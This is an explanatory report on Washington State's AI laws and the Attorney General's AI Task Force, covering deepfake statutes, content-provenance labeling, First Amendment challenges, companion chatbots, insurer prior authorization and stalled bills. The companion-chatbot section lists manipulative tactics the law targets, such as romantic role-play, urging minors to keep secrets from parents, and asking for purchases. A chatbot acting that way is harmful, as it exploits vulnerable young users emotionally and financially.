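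BakerHostetler's *Washington State Broadly Criminalizes All Malicious Deepfakes* (2025) calls this the first US law to do so, where other laws had covered only sexual or political fakes. "All" is slightly too strong, because the fake must show an "actual and identifiable individual". The law clearly covers a scammer who clones a man's voice and sends his grandmother a recording asking for bail money, but not one who invents a financial adviser with a generated face. Ordinary fraud and theft laws would still apply to the scammer with the invented adviser.

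Intent to embarrass someone isn't enough either. The original text of the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1205* included intent to "humiliate", but legislators removed the word before passing the bill. A student who circulates a convincing fake of a teacher to make classmates laugh may be guilty only if prosecutors show he meant to harass her.

HB 1205 may not cover a live call in which software changes a scammer's voice as he speaks, because the law covers an "audio recording" of a person's voice and such a call may not produce one. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026) uses nearly the same definition of a forged digital likeness but adds fakes "transmitted in real-time". It did not change the criminal definition in HB 1205.

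SB 5886 amends the state's personality rights law, which lets people control the use of their name, voice and face in advertising, merchandise and fundraising. Because that law is older and general, the amendment is easy to miss when counting Washington's AI laws. According to LegiScan's *WA SB5886*, it passed the Senate 47 to 0 and the House 85 to 9 and took effect on June 11, 2026. A person whose likeness a company forges for an ad can seek an injunction, actual damages, the company's profits and compensation for non-financial harm, and the company faces a $3,000 civil penalty. Nobody has to prove an intent to defraud. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law* says the law protects everyone, famous or not, and is likely to face constitutional challenges.

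### Labeling AI-made content

HB 1170 regulates the companies that make AI systems, not the people who use them to deceive. From February 1, 2027, a covered company must include provenance data in the images, video and audio that its system creates or materially alters. This data, embedded in the file or attached to it, records where the file came from. It must let users tell whether the company's system made or changed the content. The law does not cover text.

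The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) applies to systems that have more than one million monthly users and are available to consumers in Washington. A Senate committee had proposed counting only users within the state, but the final text doesn't clearly include that limit. The limit would make the threshold much harder to meet, because Washington has about eight million people.

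Companies must include the data only as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable", and they must use reasonable methods to make it hard to remove. They can meet the removal rule by following a common technical standard, such as that of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Cropping, resizing and changing colors don't count as material alterations. Video games, sales between businesses and tools that only sharpen or compress files are exempt.

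An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to offer the public a tool for detecting their AI's output, but a Senate committee removed that requirement, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report*. The law also doesn't require a visible label, or require social media sites to keep or display the hidden data. A voter who sees a fake video in her feed may therefore not see that data unless the site chooses to show it or she checks the file herself.

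Only the Attorney General can enforce the labeling rules. A separate part of HB 1170 requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even if that is obvious.

### The free-speech objection

The argument against election-deepfake laws has four premises:

1. The First Amendment protects political speech, including satire and many false statements, apart from narrow exceptions such as defamation and fraud.
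2. A law aimed at fake depictions of candidates restricts speech because of its content. The state must therefore show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, a test called strict scrutiny.
3. Fair elections are a compelling interest, but rebuttals, fact-checks and defamation suits protect them with less restriction.
4. Allowing fakes that carry a label does not solve the problem, because the state is then forcing speakers to deliver its message.

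Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted this reasoning in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy as "Mr. Reagan", had made a mock campaign ad in 2024 with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed AB 2839, which banned knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive election content. The ban began 120 days before an election and sometimes continued for 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Parodies needed a label (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*).

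Mendez blocked the law in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity" but thought censorship was the wrong answer (The Washington Times, 2025). In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, Kohls's lawyers write that Mendez also found the law too vague, objected that it let people sue over fakes that had not injured them, and concluded that a compulsory label would "kill the joke".

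California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that also covers Washington. However, the arguments the institute describes concern AB 2655, a companion law that required large platforms to remove deepfakes. Mendez had struck that law down under Section 230. The appeal may therefore not answer the question about labels.

In September 2026, Susan Watters, another federal judge in the same circuit, ruled against Montana's election-deepfake law in a case involving a political action committee accused of breaking it, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Neither trial-court ruling binds a judge in Washington.

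Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota's attorney general has asked a federal judge to dismiss X Corp.'s challenge to the state's deepfake law, arguing that the social media company has not shown a credible threat of prosecution. The case may therefore end without a ruling on free speech.

Washington's election law is easier to defend than California's on the third premise because it allows any fake that carries the label. Only the candidate shown can sue, only the sponsor can owe damages, and the period it covers is half as long as California's. But unlike AB 2839, it has no malice requirement. The fourth premise also applies to it in full, because a label in the ad's largest type, on screen throughout, would spoil a comedian's video in Washington just as it would in California.

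The state's best reply is that courts have long accepted rules requiring political ads to name their sponsors, and have judged those rules by a more lenient test. Requiring five accurate words about how a video was made is arguably no more of a burden. Opponents can answer that the word "manipulated" signals to viewers that they should distrust the message, whereas a sponsor's name identifies the speaker.

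Washington's Supreme Court has also been strict about laws that restrict election speech. In *Rickert v. Public Disclosure Commission* (2007), it struck down a ban on knowingly false statements about candidates, partly because the ban did not require the statements to be defamatory. SB 5152 doesn't require defamation either. It would probably survive a challenge involving a realistic, unlabeled attack ad, but is much more likely to fail in one involving a parody.

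The objection is weaker against Washington's other deepfake laws. HB 1205 exempts satire and mainly targets fraud and threats, which the First Amendment does not protect. Fake intimate images add little to political debate and clearly harm the people in them. A federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make such images, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

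That case is now before the Eighth Circuit. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, notes that Minnesota's ban imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable regardless of what it knew or intended, and that the court may decide what state of mind the Constitution requires. HB 1999 is less open to challenge on this point because it punishes the person who knowingly shares an image, not the company whose software made it.

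## The Attorney General's AI Task Force and the fate of its recommendations

SB 5838 created the Task Force in 2024 to advise the Legislature but gave it no regulatory power. Over two years the Task Force made eleven recommendations. Legislators enacted four in whole or part, considered four others without passing them, and introduced no bill on the remaining three.

The Legislature asked the Task Force to identify high-risk uses of AI, propose guiding principles and suggest laws, with particular attention to discrimination. It also asked for ideas to help the state's AI industry grow, such as grants and training.

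### Who sat on the Task Force

Legislators held four of the Task Force's 19 seats, one for each party in each chamber, and state offices held another four. Business had four, held by Microsoft and the trade associations for technology, retail and hospitality. Organized labor, the police and the universities had one each. The other four were for community groups, but a senior director at the software company Salesforce held the seat for the LGBTQ+ community, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office's member list.

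Eight subcommittees each heard from experts and drafted recommendations, which staff sent to more than 300 people for comment before the full Task Force voted in public. Businesses and tribal governments also had advisory groups. Tribal representatives were most concerned about keeping control of their own data while using AI, according to the Washington State AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025).

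The process was slow. At the first meeting, in July 2024, Changlin Li of a Seattle AI safety group objected to waiting two years for final recommendations and said "we must think in months and weeks", according to the Washington Examiner's *Attorney General's AI Task Force holds its first meeting*. The Task Force spent its 2024 meetings mainly on getting organized, according to the preliminary report of the Washington State AI Task Force (2024), and made one recommendation that December. It approved eight more in August and September 2025 and the last two in April 2026, both times after that year's legislative session had ended.

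### The eleven recommendations

The interim report gives the vote totals for its eight recommendations. *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (2026), by Christine Brewer, a lobbyist for an insurance agents' association, lists what happened to all eleven recommendations. The vote counts below leave out abstentions and absences.

| Recommendation | Vote | Bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it easier to prosecute fabricated sexual images of minors | Adopted December 2024 | SB 5105 | Enacted with changes |
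| Let only clinicians deny care as medically unnecessary | 15–0 | SB 5395 | Enacted |
| Make police disclose their use of AI | 11–3 | SB 6002 | Enacted for license plate readers only |
| Regulate companion chatbots | Adopted April 2026 | HB 2225 | Enacted a month before the vote |
| Require risk management for high-risk AI | 13–0 | HB 2157, SB 6284 | Died without a floor vote |
| Make developers describe their training data | 14–1 | HB 1168 | Died |
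| Develop guidelines for AI at work | 13–0 | Amendment to HB 1833 | Rejected |
| Create grants for AI innovation | 14–0 | HB 1833 | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
| Adopt federal principles for trustworthy AI | 13–1 | None | No action |
| Invest in schools and AI education | 14–0 | None | No action |
| Create a permanent advisory body on AI | 15 in favor | None | No action |

Police disclosure drew the most dissent, with three members voting no. The voting record doesn't give their reasons.

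The Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026) overstated the Task Force's influence when it announced with the final report that four recommendations had been enacted. Ferguson signed HB 2225 on March 24, 2026, a month before the Task Force recommended regulating companion chatbots on April 24. SB 5395 was already before the Legislature when the Task Force endorsed its approach, and the sponsor of SB 6002 credited a University of Washington report. Only SB 5105 clearly began with a Task Force recommendation.

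### Companion chatbots

The Washington State Legislature passed HB 2225 by 43 to 5 in the Senate and 74 to 21 in the House, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The detailed rules described here come from the Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version the House first passed. The Senate then amended the bill, so some details may differ in the final law.

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) describes the enacted definition in much the same terms. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose, a general assistant that remembers its users could qualify even if the company sells it as a writing aid. IAPP's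 *A view from DC* cites HB 2225 as a prime example of bills that impose requirements on any service meeting an often broad definition of a companion chatbot.

The exemptions probably don't settle this. An airline's customer service bot is exempt if it only rebooks flights. Hunton also lists "general virtual assistants" as exempt, but the House text limits that exemption to stand-alone voice devices, such as smart speakers, that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotion.

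The company that offers the chatbot must tell users at the start of a conversation that the chatbot isn't human, and repeat this at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human.

Stricter rules apply if the company knows that a user is under 18 or aims the chatbot at minors. The reminder must then appear every hour, and the company must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and manipulative ways of prolonging an emotional relationship. The text lists eight such techniques, including romantic role-play, excessive praise, encouraging secrecy from parents, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. For example, the company must try to prevent the chatbot from telling a 14-year-old who says good night that it will be lonely without her. One such answer doesn't prove a violation, because the company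 only has to take reasonable measures. The House text doesn't require age checks, so a teenager who uses a general-purpose chatbot without revealing her age may get only the adult protections.

For users of any age, the company must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including eating disorders, and for referring people to a crisis line. It must publish the protocol and the number of referrals it made in the previous year. California's similar law lacks Washington's stronger limits on manipulative techniques, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

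### Will the chatbot law bring private lawsuits?

University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo told the July 2026 panel on the task force's final report that the chatbot law would be "blood in the water for the plaintiffs' bar", the lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people. GeekWire reported his two reasons.

The first concerns negligence, where the person suing normally has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Calo said that courts could treat any violation of HB 2225 as "negligence per se", meaning that the violation would itself prove that failure. Washington law appears to rule that out, because under RCW 5.40.050 violating a statute is only evidence of negligence, except in a few areas such as drunk driving and smoke alarms. A jury could still give that evidence great weight, which could matter most in the worst cases, since a negligence claim can cover physical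 injury and death.

Calo's second reason is correct. HB 2225 makes a violation an unfair or deceptive act under the Consumer Protection Act, so individuals can sue. LexBlog notes that the provision follows the one in the My Health My Data Act. As under that act, the plaintiff must therefore prove that the violation injured her business or property. A parent whose daughter became emotionally dependent on a chatbot could not recover for the distress alone. If the chatbot had urged the girl to buy it gifts, the money spent could count as an injury.

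Morgan Lewis points out that Washington also doesn't offer statutory damages, which are fixed sums that a plaintiff can collect without proving the size of her loss. Oregon's chatbot law does offer them. Private suits in Washington will therefore probably concentrate on subscriptions and purchases, where many users may have lost money in the same way. Calo expects the Attorney General, who can't pursue every violation, to focus more on companies like Meta than on small startups.

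### Health insurers

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. SB 5395 passed 49 to 0 in the Senate and 94 to 0 in the House, and its limits on AI took effect on June 11, 2026.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) lets an insurer use AI to approve a request without human review, but only a physician or other licensed health professional may deny one as not medically necessary. The professional must consider the patient's medical history, her individual circumstances and her doctor's recommendation. The AI may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and the insurance commissioner can audit the insurer's procedures for using it.

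The sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, argued that "only physicians should have the power to make these determinations" (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). But the law also lets other licensed professionals deny care within their field.

A doctor who approves whatever the software suggests is a harder problem. Suppose a system marks 200 requests for denial and a physician confirms each one in ten seconds. AI would not be the "sole means" of denial, but the insurer would still be breaking the law, because no one can review a medical history in ten seconds. Proving it would be difficult without the insurer's internal records. The denial notice must state the reviewer's credentials and specialty, which would at least show whether the reviewer worked in an unrelated field, such as a dermatologist rejecting heart surgery.

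The law covers private insurers and the state's public employee plans. It leaves out the managed care organizations that run most Medicaid coverage, although the Legislature said that low-income patients deserve the same protection and that it intends to include them "as soon as feasible".

### Police AI

The Task Force wanted police agencies to disclose all the AI they use. It also wanted officers to confirm they had checked any report that AI wrote or extensively changed, because AI can invent events and the report may end up in court. SB 6002 carries out only part of the first request, by regulating government use of automated license plate readers. The Task Force had raised concerns about how agencies secure, keep and share the readers' data.

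SB 6002 doesn't cover predictive policing software or AI-written reports. Facial recognition already had its own state law, which requires public notice and testing. For written reports, much depends on local practice. The King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, for example, has told police it won't accept AI-generated reports.

### The bills that stalled

HB 2157, sponsored by Representative Cindy Ryu, was the most ambitious of the failed bills. It would have required developers of high-risk AI and businesses that use it to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring, insurance, lending, housing and school admissions. According to Brewer, a court could have ordered a company to change its practices but not to pay damages. Senator Marko Liias, a Task Force member, introduced SB 6284 on the same subject.

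The Task Force recommended that companies adopt a recognized risk-management framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and publish how they manage those risks. It also asked legislators to consider banning some uses of AI.

HB 1168, from Representative Clyde Shavers, another Task Force member, dealt with AI training data. The Task Force recommended that developers disclose where their data came from, how much they used, how they prepared it and how well it represented different groups. For example, a buyer of facial recognition software could learn that its training images showed mostly white faces, and so expect more errors with other people's faces. Trade secrets would have stayed protected. At the end of 2025 the bill was in the House Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills' costs.

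HB 1833 would have created a grant program for AI innovation. The Task Force wanted the grants to favor small businesses and projects that benefit the public, with outside money matching any state funds. The bill passed the House but died in the Senate's budget committee, Ways and Means. Legislators also rejected an amendment on workplace AI guidelines. The Task Force had supported having workers and employers write such guidelines together and said AI should never be the only basis for major employment decisions.

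### What the Task Force rejected

The Task Force voted down three further proposals on April 24, 2026, according to Citizen Portal's *AI task force backs standing advisory body* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the meeting.

- A proposal to give unions six months' notice of major changes involving generative AI failed by 8 to 9. Katy Ruckle, the state's chief privacy officer, had presented it along with guidelines for government use of AI.
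- A proposal on data centers, including possible protections for electricity customers, failed by 6 to 10.
- A proposal to strengthen public employees' right to bargain over AI failed by 3 to 12.

Labor argued that workers need a say before a system affects their pay or job security. Supporters pointed to payroll errors after recent changes to personnel software. Opponents objected to the cost and said bargaining could interfere with managers' right to run their agencies.

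Charlie Brown, speaking for a coalition of data centers, said that electricity rates were outside the Task Force's scope and should be left to utilities and their regulator. But in its interim report, the Task Force had promised to examine data centers' energy use, and cited an estimate that they consume nearly 6% of the state's electricity. Mary Joyce, a policy consultant, warned against dropping electricity from the proposal. She also objected to making the proposed permanent body advisory, saying this would weaken it.

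The Task Force also surveyed workers about AI through an online questionnaire. *How does AI impact you?* (2026), from the labor news site The Stand, invited readers to take it. Because participation was voluntary, the results can't reliably show what Washington workers as a whole think.

### Why did the narrow bills pass?

Yuki Ishizuka, who chaired the Task Force for the Attorney General's Office, told the July panel that the successful bills dealt with clearer harm to consumers. It is much easier to explain why a computer shouldn't refuse someone surgery than how a missing description of training data harms anyone. The votes fit this explanation, since no legislator opposed SB 5395 on final passage. But job applicants rejected by an algorithm usually don't know that an algorithm rejected them, and this harm is partly invisible because companies don't have to disclose it.

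Industry opposition also mattered. At Task Force meetings, technology representatives opposed rules that would add "procedural hoops" for developers, and companies complained about the legal cost of following different rules in each state. Jacob Colker, who runs a startup incubator, said at a panel it hosted that a five-person company doesn't have the legal staff of a trillion-dollar one. Jai Jaisimha, a former startup founder whose group, the Transparency Coalition, supports regulation, replied that disclosure is standard in other industries.

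The passage of HB 1170, the labeling law, suggests that cost and reach mattered more than whether a bill was narrow. The law places transparency duties on AI developers in general, but it covers only the largest AI systems, and legislators had dropped its detection-tool requirement. HB 2157 would have covered employers, landlords, lenders and insurers that merely use AI, which gave many more businesses a reason to oppose it.

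The state budget is a good explanation for why the grants failed and school funding saw no action, since both proposals needed money. The Task Force acknowledged the state's "continuing fiscal challenges". The budget explains less about HB 2157, which mainly put costs on companies.

Federal pressure probably had a smaller effect in Washington than elsewhere. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that called on Congress to override state AI laws with a "minimally-burdensome" national policy. In the same order he created a group to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. GeekWire reported that Utah legislators withdrew a bill after a White House memo, and that Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law, which the order had named. HB 2157 closely resembled the original Colorado law, so its supporters lost their best-known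 model.

HB 1168 had already stalled before the federal executive order was issued, and Washington passed five AI laws afterward. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress or a court would have to do that. The order also told officials not to propose overriding state laws that protect children, which would help HB 2225.

Some legislators think the state has done too little. "We are so behind," said Representative Mia Gregerson, who sponsored some of the broad bills. She wants state money to retrain rideshare drivers who lose work to autonomous vehicles.

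### Plans for 2027

The Task Force has finished its work, and Ishizuka now leads a new Tech Policy Team in the Attorney General's Office. The team can continue the research, but it answers to the Attorney General. Creating the permanent advisory body that the Task Force recommended would instead require legislation.

Shavers has been consulting on a draft that would change Washington's product liability law for AI. According to Brewer, a company would get a "rebuttable liability shield" if it documented its risk testing and disclosed known risks. Products likely to reach minors would also need age or content safeguards. The shield would make such a company harder to sue, but an injured person could still overcome it with enough evidence. Startups might welcome clear requirements, though the draft's effect would depend largely on whether careful paperwork could protect a company that sold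 a dangerous product.

The draft would also create a "sandbox" in which companies could test AI systems for up to 18 months with relief from some regulations, provided they report to the state every quarter.

Legislators can begin filing bills for the 2027 session on December 7, 2026, and Brewer expects some form of Shavers's draft to be among them. The stalled bills died with the 2025–26 cycle, so their supporters will have to introduce new ones. A new version of HB 2157 will also need a different House sponsor, because Ryu has left the House to run for the Senate.
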